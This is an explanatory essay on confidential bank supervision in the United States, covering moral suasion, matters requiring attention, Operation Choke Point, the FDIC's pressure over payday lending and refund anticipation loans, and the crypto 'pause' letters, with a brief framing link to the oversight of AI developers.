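# Confidential supervisory pressure beyond statutory purposes: Operation Choke Point, debanking and the oversight of AI developers

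## How can a bank supervisor change what a bank does without giving an order?

Bank supervision in the United States is the continuing examination of banks by regulators, mostly out of public view. It differs from rulemaking, where an agency publishes requirements for every bank, and from litigation, where a judge hears both sides. Examiners read a bank's files, question its managers and tell them what looks wrong, and the managers usually change it. Critics fear that officials can use these private conversations to cut lawful but unpopular businesses off from banking. Members of Congress alleged that this happened under Operation Choke Point, an anti-fraud initiative that Justice Department lawyers proposed in November 2012. Americans now debate such cases as "debanking," which means that a bank closes, refuses or restricts a customer's account or services, whatever the reason. Confidential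 oversight of AI developers would raise the same fear in another industry.

### Who supervises, and for what purposes

Who supervises a bank depends largely on its charter, which is its licence to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises 986 institutions, mainly national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises 2,700 institutions, mostly state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members, as well as the holding companies that own banks. State-chartered banks also have a state supervisor, which either examines them jointly with the federal agency or alternates with it. A banking group can therefore have several supervisors, and a change of policy at one does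 not bind the others.

Congress gave the federal agencies these powers mainly to protect safety and soundness, which means keeping banks from practices that endanger them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets an agency act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Courts have often borrowed a definition from John Horne, a regulator who told Congress in 1966 that the phrase covered imprudent conduct that could cause abnormal risk, loss or damage to a bank, its shareholders or the insurance funds. In the same debate, Representative Wright Patman said the new powers "relate strictly to the insurance risk" and to assuring the public of sound banks. Solvency is not examiners' only proper concern, because they also check compliance with consumer protection and anti-money-laundering law.

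The first binding definition of an unsafe or unsound practice took effect on 2 November 2026, in a joint rule by the OCC (2026) and the FDIC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which pays depositors when an insured bank fails. Harm means financial losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, and excludes reputational damage unconnected with the bank's finances.

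### The steps from a remark to an order

The least formal way for a supervisor to change what a bank does is to talk to it. An examiner reviewing a file might remark that a line of business looks troublesome, or ask whether the bank is sure it wants that business. When the examiner means to change the bank's conduct this way, before or instead of formal action, this is called moral suasion. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General (FDIC OIG), the agency's internal auditor, reviewed the agency's manuals for *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). Under two of them, moral suasion or a written recommendation was enough to address many problems. Examiners commonly used moral suasion, but no FDIC policy defined it.

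The next step is written criticism, which the OCC and the FDIC now divide into two grades. A supervisory observation identifies a weakness that the bank does not have to fix. Examiners cannot demand an action plan or upgrade the observation merely because the bank declined to act. A matter requiring attention (MRA) goes to the board of directors, and the bank must correct the problem. Examiners may issue an MRA when the bank has actually violated a banking law, or when an imprudent practice "could reasonably be expected" to cause material financial harm, which is a lower probability than "likely".

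An MRA is still less than an order. The agencies accept that failing to fix one is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, although it can lead to an enforcement action. MRAs also predate the agencies' cease-and-desist powers. A 1951 handbook for national bank examiners already described comments on matters requiring attention as among the most important parts of a report, fifteen years before Congress granted those powers. The Federal Reserve did not join the 2026 rule. It adopted a comparable standard only as guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a rule, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) points out in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*.

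Supervisors also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known as CAMELS. The grades are secret. When a bank gets a 3 or worse, the FDIC generally starts corrective action, which may be informal, either a resolution that the bank's own board adopts or a memorandum of understanding between the board and the agency. Ratings also affect what banks and their holding companies are allowed to do. A holding company whose banks lose their "well managed" status can lose access to certain financial activities and to faster handling of applications. A bank that wants to open a branch or buy a competitor needs its supervisor's consent, which the supervisor can refuse or delay.

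An agency's strongest tools are formal orders, which can make a bank cease a practice, fine it, remove its officers or end its deposit insurance. The agency must show legal grounds that the bank can contest, and it must publish the final order. Most supervision does not go that far. When the FDIC turned against refund anticipation loans, which are advances on an expected tax refund, it first criticized them in examinations. It then sent letters asking three banks for plans to stop making the loans, and later applied much heavier pressure. All three had left the business by April 2012.

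There is a good case for the lower steps, because a bank can fail faster than litigation moves, and supervisors have to speak to its managers before the losses are certain. Opponents of the 2026 rule argued that a narrower standard would keep examiners from catching trouble early, and pointed to the 2008 crisis, when banks' products changed faster than the regulations did. The OCC and the FDIC answered that examiners could have issued even the narrower MRA to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, over its exposure to rising interest rates, because they could reasonably have foreseen during 2022 that rates would rise.

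### Why the process is confidential

Officials justify secrecy as a way to prevent bank runs and encourage candour. If depositors learned that examiners had found a weakness, they might withdraw their money and turn a repairable problem into a failure. Managers would admit less if they expected their admissions to be published, and examiners would soften their criticism for fear of the damage it might do. The OCC (2026) repeated both arguments in its August proposal to loosen its disclosure rules, *OCC Rules Regarding the Availability of OCC Information*.

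These rules protect confidential supervisory information, meaning examination reports, ratings, supervisory letters and related records. Under the OCC rule that the proposal would replace, a bank needs the agency's prior approval to disclose this information, with narrow exceptions. The bank may show it to its own directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and sometimes to consultants, when business requires it. The rule also refers to criminal penalties, and the OCC now concedes that this has deterred banks from even asking for permission. The FDIC has been stricter. According to Mondaq's *Nofziger and Raice Recommend FDIC Modernize Rules Governing Confidential Supervisory Information*, it was the only federal banking agency that made banks get authorisation before showing such information to their outside lawyers, which could delay an appeal with a short deadline. The FDIC has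 since proposed to let banks share confidential information with specified recipients without prior approval, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported in July.

A customer who has lost an account is not on any of these lists, so the bank may not show the customer an examiner's letter or paraphrase it. The OCC's proposal would largely keep this rule. A bank could freely disclose papers it wrote for its own business purposes, but not supervisory feedback or a summary of it. So a bank that closed an account partly on its own judgement and partly because of an examiner's remark could disclose the first reason but not the second.

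Of the two arguments for secrecy, preventing bank runs and protecting candour, the second is the main reason to hide an examiner's dislike of a customer. News of that dislike almost certainly would not start a run, though news that the bank was short of cash could. The OCC itself now thinks that its rules "over prioritize" confidentiality and leave the public too little information to hold the agency to account.

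### Why a bank takes a hint

A bank that hears a doubtful remark about a customer has a sum to do. On one side is the yearly profit from the account. On the other is the chance that keeping it will tip the bank into a lower rating that year, multiplied by what the lower rating would cost. The bank does better to close the account when

chance of a downgrade × cost of a downgrade > yearly profit from the customer.

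Suppose a bank earns $40,000 a year from a fireworks retailer (the figures here are invented). A downgrade of its supervisory rating from 2 to 3 would cost it $6 million in consultants, staff time and a postponed acquisition. Before the examination, the managers put the chance that this account would cause a downgrade at 0.1 per cent. The expected cost is $6,000, so they keep the retailer. Then the examiner asks, in passing, why a bank like theirs would want the fireworks trade. The managers raise their estimate to 2 per cent. The expected cost is now $120,000, three times what the account earns, so they close it.

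The break-even point is $40,000 divided by $6 million, or about 0.67 per cent. Any remark that raises the managers' estimate above that figure is enough to change the bank's decision, so the examiner need not threaten anyone or even intend the result. The calculation leaves out the retailer's own loss, so the bank would decide the same way even if being without an account ruined the retailer.

If the bank served 200 such retailers, it would earn $8 million a year from them, more than the whole cost of the downgrade. On these figures, it would keep them even if the downgrade were certain. Informal pressure is therefore likely to work best on banks with only a few customers in a disfavoured trade, and worst on banks that specialise in it. Specialists are still vulnerable, though, because a supervisor who objects to a bank's main business can go on to measures that cost the bank much more than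 one downgrade.

The OCC cites rates of $300 to $1,200 an hour for the top consulting firms that some banks hire to deal with an MRA or an enforcement action. It expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year in total because it will issue fewer MRAs. That is roughly $100,000 per institution, though large banks surely account for most of it. The chance of a downgrade is much harder to estimate than these costs, and secrecy keeps managers from discussing it with other banks. A nervous bank may therefore close accounts that no official wanted closed.

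In its analysis of the 2026 rule, the FDIC acknowledged that negative feedback in examinations may discourage banks from taking part in certain activities and reduce the services they offer, but said it had no data to measure this effect. The American Action Forum, a think tank, goes further and says that informal communications such as MRAs "often operate as de facto mandates".

The new limits on supervisory observations should weaken an examiner's hints, because a bank can now ignore an observation without giving the examiner grounds for an MRA. But the agencies can still use the facts behind an observation when they set ratings, and most of the cost in the example comes from the rating. Crowell & Moring therefore suggest that banks may wish to keep tracking observations and recording their responses, though the rule doesn't require it. Banks that do this will still be treating optional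 comments as something they may have to answer for. A May 2026 proposal to tie CAMELS ratings more closely to financial condition would do more to change a bank's calculation, but it was still pending when the agencies issued their rule.

Banks can appeal "material supervisory determinations", but an examiner's informal question is hard to fit under that heading. A bank that appeals must also keep dealing with the same examiners. In *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), the OCC proposed to make its appeals more independent, with an appeals board, a fresh review of each case and stronger prohibitions on retaliation. These changes would help a bank that had received a matter requiring attention (MRA), but would probably do little for one that had only heard a remark.

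### Four kinds of case

A bank makes the same calculation whether the pressure on it is legitimate or illegitimate, so its giving way does not show whether the supervisor did anything wrong. Complaints about supervision tend to conflate four situations that require different evidence. Suppose again that a bank closes its fireworks retailers' accounts after an examination.

The agency may have acted outside its authority. Suppose the examiner issued an MRA because the retailers' warehouses broke local zoning law. No banking statute authorizes the examiner to enforce zoning law, and under the 2026 rule a zoning violation could not support an MRA even if the bank itself had committed it. The letter and the law are enough to decide the matter, whatever the examiner's motive. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1981 in a case about Gulf Federal, a savings association. The supervisor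 wanted to intervene because the public might lose confidence in the institution, and the court objected that this rationale "would result in open-ended supervision".

Or the agency may have acted within its authority for an improper purpose. The bank's records on its customers really are too thin to satisfy anti-money-laundering law, and the examiner may issue an MRA for that. But the examiner does so because a superior wants the fireworks trade gone, and passes over identical gaps in the files of furniture shops. The stated reason is true and lawful, and it is also a pretext: a permitted reason that hides an impermissible one. Only internal messages or a comparison with the furniture shops would reveal it, and the secrecy rules cover both. (Whether pressure on a bank also violates the constitutional rights of its customers is a separate question, on which the courts have their own tests.)

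In another version, the agency has the power and an honest motive but breaks its own written policy. Its manual requires examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing, with reasons, but an examiner who is sincerely worried about fraud telephones instead. The FDIC OIG described much of the FDIC's conduct in the Choke Point years this way, as within the agency's broad powers but not always consistent with its written policy and guidance. The remedy depends on whether the policy is in a regulation or a manual. Agencies have had to follow their own regulations since the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Accardi*, but a manual binds them much less firmly. The principle that a bank need not act on a supervisory observation is now in a regulation, so an examiner who insists on action violates that regulation.

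Finally, legitimate supervision can incidentally burden an industry. The bank has lent so heavily to fireworks retailers that fireworks bans across the state in one dry summer would wipe out most of its capital. The examiner issues an MRA, the bank cuts back, and retailers who did nothing wrong lose their credit. They are no better off than if the concern were a pretext, but the bank's loan book shows that the risk is real, and the examiner would have issued the same MRA over equally concentrated loans to ski resorts.

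The retailers get the same closing letter in every case, so they cannot tell which of these things happened, and more than one may have happened at once. An examiner who wants to get rid of the fireworks trade has good reason to ignore the manual and phone the bank instead, because a written recommendation could later expose the motive.

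## What did Operation Choke Point do, and what did the investigations find?

The name Operation Choke Point is used for two government efforts that took place at about the same time. The Justice Department ran an anti-fraud initiative under that name and subpoenaed banks and payment companies in 2013. The FDIC was discouraging some of the banks it supervised from serving payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans that borrowers promise to repay from their next paycheck. Critics in Congress treated the two efforts as one campaign against lawful industries. How closely the agencies worked together is still disputed. The evidence about each also differs in kind, because prosecutors wrote memos about their aims while FDIC examiners did much of their persuading in conversation.

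### Why prosecutors went after banks

A merchant that wants to take payments directly from customers' accounts needs a bank to put its debits into the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that also carries salaries and insurance premiums. Many merchants reach the network through a third-party payment processor, a company that has an account at a bank and submits debits for hundreds or thousands of clients. The bank knows the processor but usually not the merchants behind it, and anti-money-laundering rules generally do not apply to processors. A fraudulent merchant can therefore debit people across the country through a bank that has never dealt with it. The bank can still check how many debits are returned because customers dispute them.

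The lawyers who proposed the operation in November 2012 wanted to investigate banks and processors suspected of handling payments for fraudulent merchants. A bank that dropped one dishonest processor would cut off all of that processor's merchants at once. The lawyers also counted on deterrence. In their proposal, quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), they predicted that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would "scrutinize immediately" their relationships.

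From February to August 2013 the department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks that the FDIC supervised. By July 2015, according to the FDIC OIG, it had sued three institutions and told most of the subpoenaed institutions that it had finished reviewing them. Some of the fraud was clear. CommerceWest Bank in California had let a processor make millions of dollars' worth of unauthorised debits, and it settled civil and criminal charges in March 2015. One merchant had charged hundreds of thousands of people a payday-loan referral fee that they never agreed to. Other banks had warned CommerceWest, but it did not stop the debits or file the required suspicious activity report.

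The legal basis was weaker. The department used section 951 of FIRREA, a law Congress passed in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. The section lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for mail or wire fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution", and issue subpoenas without a judge's approval. The committee's Republican majority staff objected that Congress had meant to protect banks from fraud, whereas the victims here were consumers. An internal Justice Department memo conceded that the section was not designed mainly for consumer fraud and that the banks under investigation had lost no money. It argued that serving a fraudulent merchant exposes a bank to risks, and that these risks "affect" the bank. That reading is strained, although the memo could cite one recent court decision to support it.

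### Were payday lenders the target?

The staff's larger accusation, in their May 2014 report, was that the Justice Department had created the operation to "choke out" lawful companies the administration disliked. Darrell Issa, the committee's chairman, said in the House Oversight Committee's *DOJ's Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) that if officials wanted a business closed, they should prosecute it before a judge and jury. He argued that they had avoided any check on their power by working through banks.

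The department's own status memos are the best evidence for this accusation. The April 2013 memo presented payday lending as the main subject of the work. A July memo listed internet payday lending among the "scams" under investigation. By September many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders, and officials called this "a significant accomplishment". They recognised that banks might have dropped legitimate lenders too, but saw no reason to change their plans, because those lenders could make their own case to the banks. According to the committee's staff, the department also proposed settlements that would have barred banks from doing business with whole categories of firms, including payday lenders and credit repair companies.

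The officials' stated reason was that many of the loans looked illegal. In its January 2014 complaint against Four Oaks Bank, the department said that about 97 per cent of one Texas processor's merchants at the bank were internet payday lenders. Such lenders often charge annual rates of 400 to 1,800 per cent, far above the legal limit in most states. The memos show that prosecutors wanted online payday lenders out of the banking system and accepted that lawful ones might be forced out too, but they do not show that the concern about fraud was an excuse.

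The May report offers much less evidence about other industries. Its main example of a gun dealer is a Miami shop that BankUnited dropped, writing that the shop's line of business did not match the industries the bank worked with. The passage the committee quotes does not mention a regulator. BankUnited was also a national bank, supervised by the OCC rather than the FDIC.

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, reported on 7 July 2015 that it had found no professional misconduct or abuse of authority. It did find signs of hostility to payday lenders, according to American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly*, and the Daily Signal quotes its observation that staff were "clearly pleased" by the operation's effect on the industry. TheBlaze's *Justice Dept. Clears Itself of Wrongdoing, Says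 It Didn't Target Gun Companies* (2015) quotes the office's conclusion that neither "the design nor the initial implementation" focused specifically on internet payday lenders or their practices. This conflicts with the committee's account less than it seems to, because the earliest status memo the committee relies on dates from eight weeks into the operation, and a general fraud inquiry could have narrowed to payday lending once the subpoenas turned up so much of it. But the department was reviewing its own lawyers for misconduct, which is a narrower question than whether the policy was fair to lawful lenders.

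By then little was left of the operation. American Banker's *The Choking Continues After Choke Point* points out that the July 2015 letter already referred to it in the past tense. The Justice Department formally ended it on 17 August 2017, under the Trump administration, saying it had hurt legitimate businesses.

### The FDIC's list of high-risk merchants

Operation Choke Point became notorious because of a list that the FDIC had published more than a year before the operation began. In summer 2011 the agency's journal *Supervisory Insights* ran an article on the risks of payment processors, with a table of 30 kinds of merchant associated with "high-risk" activity. The table included Ponzi schemes, debt consolidation scams and racist materials alongside coin dealers, dating services, fireworks, tobacco, firearms and ammunition. The journal did not set policy, but in January 2012 the FDIC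 issued formal guidance on payment processors, with a shorter list in a footnote that included payday loans and online sales of firearms and tobacco.

The investigators differ on where the list came from, among other points. The House Oversight Committee's staff report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's Involvement in "Operation Choke Point"* (December 2014), found no document explaining why any category was on it. FDIC staff told the inspector general's auditors that they had taken their examples from the payments industry. The auditors checked this against the policies of Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Amazon, eBay and Google, and found that each category except coin dealers and government grants was refused or treated as high-risk by at least one of the six. The staff's explanation is therefore believable, but it doesn't excuse listing gun shops alongside Ponzi schemes without comment.

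Officials wanted banks to notice the list of examples in the guidance. According to the December report, Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's acting chairman, told staff to expand it. One official worried that if the examples came too late in the document, the reader "may not get the message". The final version left out a sentence from an earlier draft acknowledging that some of the listed activities might be legitimate.

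The Justice Department then enclosed the 2012 guidance with many of its subpoenas. The committee's staff said this "weaponized" the list, because a bank would read it as a warning to drop those customers or face investigation. Justice Department employees told the auditors that they only meant to explain the risks of processors and help banks find the right documents. FDIC officials said they hadn't known about the enclosure. Whatever the prosecutors intended, a bank that received its own regulator's list of suspect trades with a federal subpoena had good reason to read it as a warning.

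The investigations disagree about how much the FDIC helped the Justice Department. The December report calls the FDIC an active partner, citing meetings in spring 2013, the prosecutors' description of the FDIC as a "partner agency", and an FDIC lawyer's joke that the operation was "our DOJ/Spike Lee Joint". The FDIC OIG called the agency's part "inconsequential". Its auditors found that two staff lawyers handled most of the communication with the department and together recorded about 50 hours on the matter, much of it spent getting access to a Justice Department database. The committee's staff wrote that these lawyers then used the database to take part in the operation. The lawyers told the auditors that they never looked at the data, because an FDIC executive ordered them not to after the press coverage began. Neither account cites access logs, which might show whether they did.

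In July 2014 the FDIC removed the lists from the article and the guidance, saying the lists had created a "misperception" that the agency discouraged banks from serving those merchants.

### What the inspector general's audit found

The 2015 audit is the most complete study of how the FDIC treated banks with customers on the list. The auditors identified 130 banks that dealt with processors or risky merchants, or that otherwise seemed relevant. They picked 25 by judgement, then dropped two after finding that they had no such customers. Because the sample wasn't random, the results can't be generalised to the more than 4,000 banks the FDIC then supervised. The auditors read the remaining 23 banks' examination reports and correspondence, but not the examiners' working papers, and interviewed executives at 19 of the banks.

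The investigators found no case outside payday lending in which the FDIC had pressed a bank to refuse a merchant on the list. No executive reported pressure over a firearms or tobacco seller. Of the 18 banks whose executives knew of the 2011 article, 14 had not read it as discouraging business with the listed merchants, and 4 had. However, the finding about merchants does not cover pressure over payment processors. Executives at three banks said the FDIC had pushed them to drop processors, and two of the three believed the order came from Washington. A bank that drops a processor also drops every merchant that processor serves, including lawful ones that no examiner mentioned.

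The audit confirms much of what the committee alleged about payday lending. The FDIC first targeted banks that made payday loans themselves. Only 12 of the more than 5,200 banks it supervised did so in 2005, and by August 2006 it had got all 12 to stop. Some officials then extended their objection to banks that only processed payments for payday lenders, although the FDIC's payday guidance expressly did not cover that service. The auditors found two written attempts to discourage this processing.

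The first began in October 2012, when an examiner in the Chicago region noticed that a bank had an unusual number of returned ACH payments. Nearly all came from one payday lender. Examiners visited in December and found the bank's fraud controls reasonable, though they recommended some improvements. The regional office still decided to get the bank to drop the lender. A field supervisor told the bank's executives that the main concern was reputation, because the lender had an "F" from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that rates companies. On 15 February 2013 the regional director wrote to the bank's board that activities related to payday lending were generally "unacceptable for an insured depository institution". American Banker's *DOJ, FDIC Watchdogs to Probe Actions in Operation Choke Point* identifies the recipient as an Ohio bank.

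The state regulator had no objection to the lender, and a consultant hired by the bank found no significant risk in the relationship. In June the bank gave in, complaining that the FDIC could force it to end a relationship merely because of a possible risk to its reputation. The next day the field supervisor emailed a colleague that they were succeeding "through moral persuasion" and that legally "we don't have much of a position, if any". The FDIC's own papers show that it pressured the bank, that the pressure worked and that the legal case for it was weak. They also show that the region told Washington in its monthly reports from February to August that it expected the bank to end the relationship.

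The second attempt came from the Atlanta region in March 2014, six months after the FDIC publicly announced that it did not discourage banks from processing payments for lawful merchants. A field supervisor warned a bank by email that its "reputation could suffer", even with the best controls, if it processed payments for a Native American group's online payday loans. The FDIC corrected the advice only in September 2014, after someone found the email during a search of records for Congress.

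The accounts differ most over why officials did this. The committee's staff saw "personal animus", and their strongest evidence is an email in which the Atlanta regional director wrote that he "literally cannot stand pay day lending". They also found that a deputy director wanted the chairman's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they mentioned payday lenders. The auditors read similar emails and concluded that officials were following a "widely-held understanding" that the FDIC's top leaders disfavoured payday lending, rather than pursuing personal, political or moral agendas. Three of the six regional directors described such an understanding. The auditors also found no sign that the remarks about pornography reached the chairman's letters.

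The auditors' explanation fits the Chicago case better than animus does, since the director there said he was doing what he thought Washington wanted. But it is hardly an exoneration, because if regional directors acted on what they knew their leaders disliked, someone should have asked how they knew. The Chicago director recalled a meeting in late 2010 or early 2011 at which a senior official told regional directors to demand exit plans from any bank that facilitated payday lending. The official denied it, and the auditors did not pursue the matter further.

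### The refund anticipation loans

The FDIC's campaign against refund anticipation loans is the best evidence of how far the agency would go, because the inspector general followed up the audit with a separate inquiry into who did what. The campaign was not part of Operation Choke Point, and the loans were not on the list of 30. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inquiry into the FDIC's Supervisory Approach to Refund Anticipation Loans* (2016) traces the campaign to January 2008, when Sheila Bair, then FDIC chairman, asked why banks under the agency's supervision could offer these loans. Consumer groups had written to her that the loans, which tax preparers sold mostly to people on low incomes, harmed borrowers.

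In December 2009 and February 2010, the FDIC sent letters asking three banks to plan their exit, although examiners had found no weakness in the loan programme at one of them. The FDIC gained a further argument in 2010, when the tax authority said it would stop telling preparers whether it would withhold part of a customer's refund for other debts. Lenders had relied on this "debt indicator", and the FDIC decided that no bank could lend safely without it. Two banks submitted plans for managing the risk. When a first review suggested that the plans might work, FDIC officials in Washington narrowed the question and asked again.

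Washington also pressed examiners to give two of the banks lower ratings in 2010, against the examiners' judgement. It appears to have decided on one of the downgrades before the examination began. One bank wanted to buy failing banks, which a low rating prevented. In January 2011 an official told its chief executive that it could bid only if it signed an agreement to give up the loans, and the bank refused. The FDIC's lawyers had just warned that a case against the bank based mainly on safety and soundness would carry an extremely high risk of failure, because the bank had largely corrected its earlier faults and no examiner could testify that the loans were unsafe.

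On 9 February the FDIC charged that bank with unsafe practices, and another of the three wrote the same day to say it would stop making the loans. On 14 February an FDIC lawyer told the board of the third bank, which had made such loans since 1988, that Washington would use "the full force of the Corporation" unless the directors immediately agreed to stop. Asked what that meant, the lawyer said only that "nothing is off the table". The directors agreed during the meeting, and the FDIC cancelled a mass inspection of the bank's tax preparers planned for the next morning.

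The FDIC did inspect the bank that had refused, sending about 400 examiners on 15 February to make unannounced visits to 250 of its tax preparers in 36 states. The Progressive Accountant's *FDIC Swamps Republic with RAL Charges* named the bank as Republic Bank and reported that the FDIC was seeking a $2 million penalty. The examiners found violations, which the FDIC added to its charges, but according to the inquiry, the agency used the results mainly as leverage in negotiations. The bank sued, arguing that the FDIC was in effect making a new rule without the public notice that the law requires. It settled in December 2011, paying $900,000 and promising to leave the business after the 2012 tax season and never return. The inquiry concluded that the settlement appeared to give the bank better ratings and permission to buy failing banks in exchange for that promise.

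The banks had complained at the time. When one wrote to Bair and the board about an FDIC lawyer's threats, Bair asked managers to look into it, but they did not give her a full or accurate account. Two banks had also appealed their ratings, but the appeals lapsed once the FDIC filed formal charges, so the agency could end a bank's appeal by filing charges against it.

FDIC officials defended the policy in a February 2016 reply quoted in American Banker's *FDIC Strong-Armed Banks on Refund Anticipation Loans*, saying that such loans "by their very nature" carried heightened risks of bad credit, fraud and legal violations. This view had some support, since the OCC had also ordered a bank to stop making the loans. The inspector general's audit had accepted that the law allowed the FDIC to end a practice on safety or consumer protection grounds. The impropriety therefore lay mainly in the FDIC's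 methods. It drafted a policy on the loans in 2010 but never published one, so the three banks faced a prohibition they could not read or comment on.

### What the Davis Polk review could not settle

In 2018 Republican members of Congress asked the FDIC to look into the matter again, and the agency hired the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell to assess the 2015 audit. In *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing "High-Risk List" Merchants*, a letter written with two colleagues at the firm, Wainstein (2020) traces most of the audit's limits to the inspector general's early decision to conduct an audit rather than a special inquiry or an investigation, either of which would have examined what individuals did. Because an audit examines an agency's policies and procedures, the inspector general's staff questioned officials gently and did not decide whom to believe when accounts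 conflicted. The letter's main example is the disputed meeting of regional directors.

The search for documents was also weak. The auditors collected more than 423,000 emails, searched them by keyword in Outlook, and read only a selection. Wainstein reports that filings in a lawsuit by payday lenders mentioned pertinent emails that do not appear in the audit. The auditors also could not search the FDIC's memoranda of understanding with banks. This matters for the gun dealers because the committee's December report cites such memoranda, and policies that banks wrote under FDIC orders, as "prohibiting" payment processing for firearms merchants. It is unknown whether examiners demanded those clauses or cautious bankers volunteered them. The audit's finding of no pressure over firearms covers only the 23 banks in its sample, and nobody has checked the others.

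The letter also challenges the audit's conclusion that the FDIC had acted within its legal authority. The auditors gave no reasoning for this conclusion, and Davis Polk saw no legal analysis by the FDIC or its inspector general that supported discouraging lawful payday lending. The auditors seem to have relied on the FDIC's consumer protection powers, but in both written cases the FDIC's main stated concern was the bank's reputation.

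Davis Polk, whose client was the FDIC, did not fill these gaps. The inspector general withheld the interview notes and the list of people interviewed, citing confidentiality and its own independence. The firm found no new case of pressure, but said it could not rule out further cases or directives from the FDIC's leaders. The FDIC had already acknowledged, in settling the payday lenders' lawsuit in May 2019, that "certain employees" had acted inconsistently with its policies on payday lenders. Since 2015 it had also required examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing.

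Estimates of the scale differ widely. The December report asserts that more than 80 banks dropped payday lenders because of the FDIC, citing a newspaper article about the lawsuit. In four years of regional reports, the auditors found only three banks where officials had raised concerns about processing payments for payday lenders. The first number may include banks that dropped the lenders for their own reasons or under pressure from someone else, and the second leaves out anything that a regional office did not report. Better searches of the emails and memoranda could narrow the range, and might show whether the FDIC's leaders ordered the pressure. But the FDIC kept few records of what examiners said to bankers, so the number of banks they talked out of serving a customer is probably unknowable.

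## Did regulators push banks away from cryptocurrency firms?

From late 2021 to 2023, federal bank supervisors slowed or stopped many banks' plans involving crypto-assets (digital tokens such as Bitcoin). Crypto companies and Republicans in Congress call this "Operation Choke Point 2.0" and allege that the Biden administration coordinated an effort to drive a lawful industry out of the banking system, much as critics say the Obama administration did with payday lenders. Regulators did keep banks from offering their own crypto products, but there is far less evidence that they made banks close crypto companies' accounts.

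### Notify first, then wait

The OCC moved first. During the first Trump administration, it had told national banks that they could hold crypto-assets for customers, make payments over blockchains (shared ledgers that record who owns which token), and take deposits that back stablecoins (tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar). In November 2021, it began requiring a bank to tell its supervisory office about any such plans and wait for a written "non-objection", which the office would give only if it was satisfied with the bank's controls.

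The FDIC followed on 7 April 2022, asking every bank it supervised to report any current or planned crypto-related activity. The Federal Reserve made a similar request that August, and a year later it told its state member banks to obtain its non-objection before dealing in stablecoins.

Officially, the FDIC was only asking. Eberley and Pearce (2022), in *Procedures for Reviewing Notifications of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities*, a memo to the agency's regional directors, wrote that notification "is not a requirement". They also told staff that the request covered the activities of banks, "not their customers". A crypto company's ordinary business account fell outside it, and so did a loan to such a company that was not secured by crypto-assets. Accounts that held stablecoin reserves, or money belonging to a crypto company's own customers, fell inside. (The memo dates from June 2022,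 and the FDIC updated the exclusions that October.)

The memo is the best evidence that the FDIC did not set out to close crypto companies' accounts. But the memo was internal, and the FDIC did not publish it until January 2025. The public letter listed some covered activities and warned that others might emerge, so a cautious bank had to guess whether a crypto company's payroll account was covered.

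### What the FDIC wrote in the pause letters

Between March 2022 and May 2023 the FDIC sent pause letters to 24 banks, asking them to halt crypto activity or not to expand it. That number equals a quarter of the 96 banks the agency knew in January 2023 to be active or interested in crypto. The earliest letters predate the April request. The FDIC's *Bank's Bitcoin Product Proposal* (2022), a note of a call with one bank's managers, records that the agency asked the bank on 11 March to pause all crypto-related activity, after the bank had signed a contract for a service that would let customers trade Bitcoin.

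In a 2022 letter quoted by the trade publication Banking Dive, the FDIC wrote, "We respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity." The FDIC asked for a pause on all crypto activity in only two of the 25 letters it released after a records lawsuit, according to a law firm's tally on LexBlog. In nine others, it asked the bank not to expand an activity; in seven, to hold off entirely until further notice; in six, to provide more information before the launch; and in one, only to report changes.

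Most of these banks wanted to let customers buy Bitcoin through a mobile banking app, often from an outside company, according to Ledger Insights' *FDIC publishes crypto 'pause' letters including USDF consortium*. One such bank first presented its plan to FDIC staff in May 2021. It gave them an update in April 2022, sent documents that month and in June, and reported in August that it had begun testing. In October the FDIC sent another list of questions. On 21 October, more than 17 months after the first meeting, it asked the bank to "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the review was complete. In the letter, which the FDIC (2025) later released, the agency gave no date for completing the review and forbade the bank to disclose the letter.

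A bank earns nothing from a product it has not launched, so very little pressure is enough to make it give up. Travis Hill, who became the FDIC's acting chairman in January 2025, said in an FDIC press release that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying". Hill was criticising his predecessors, and some banks also had other reasons. The FDIC's *Bank's Crypto Partnership Withdrawal* (2022) acknowledged a letter from a bank that had left a Bitcoin partnership because of both the volatile market and the "evolving regulatory framework".

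### What about customers' accounts?

The pause letters contain no general instruction to drop crypto companies as customers. Keely (2025), in *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity*, concluded that the FDIC had stopped short of scrutinising traditional services to these companies. Banking Dive found that the letters did not appear to support the claim that the FDIC had ordered banks to cut off such customers. Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, disagrees. Its chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, said the letters showed "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity". That fairly describes what happened to banks' own products, but it isn't evidence that crypto companies lost their accounts. Some of the restrictions helped Coinbase. Ledger Insights points out that an accounting rule from the securities regulator kept banks from holding customers' crypto-assets,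 which left most of that business to the exchange.

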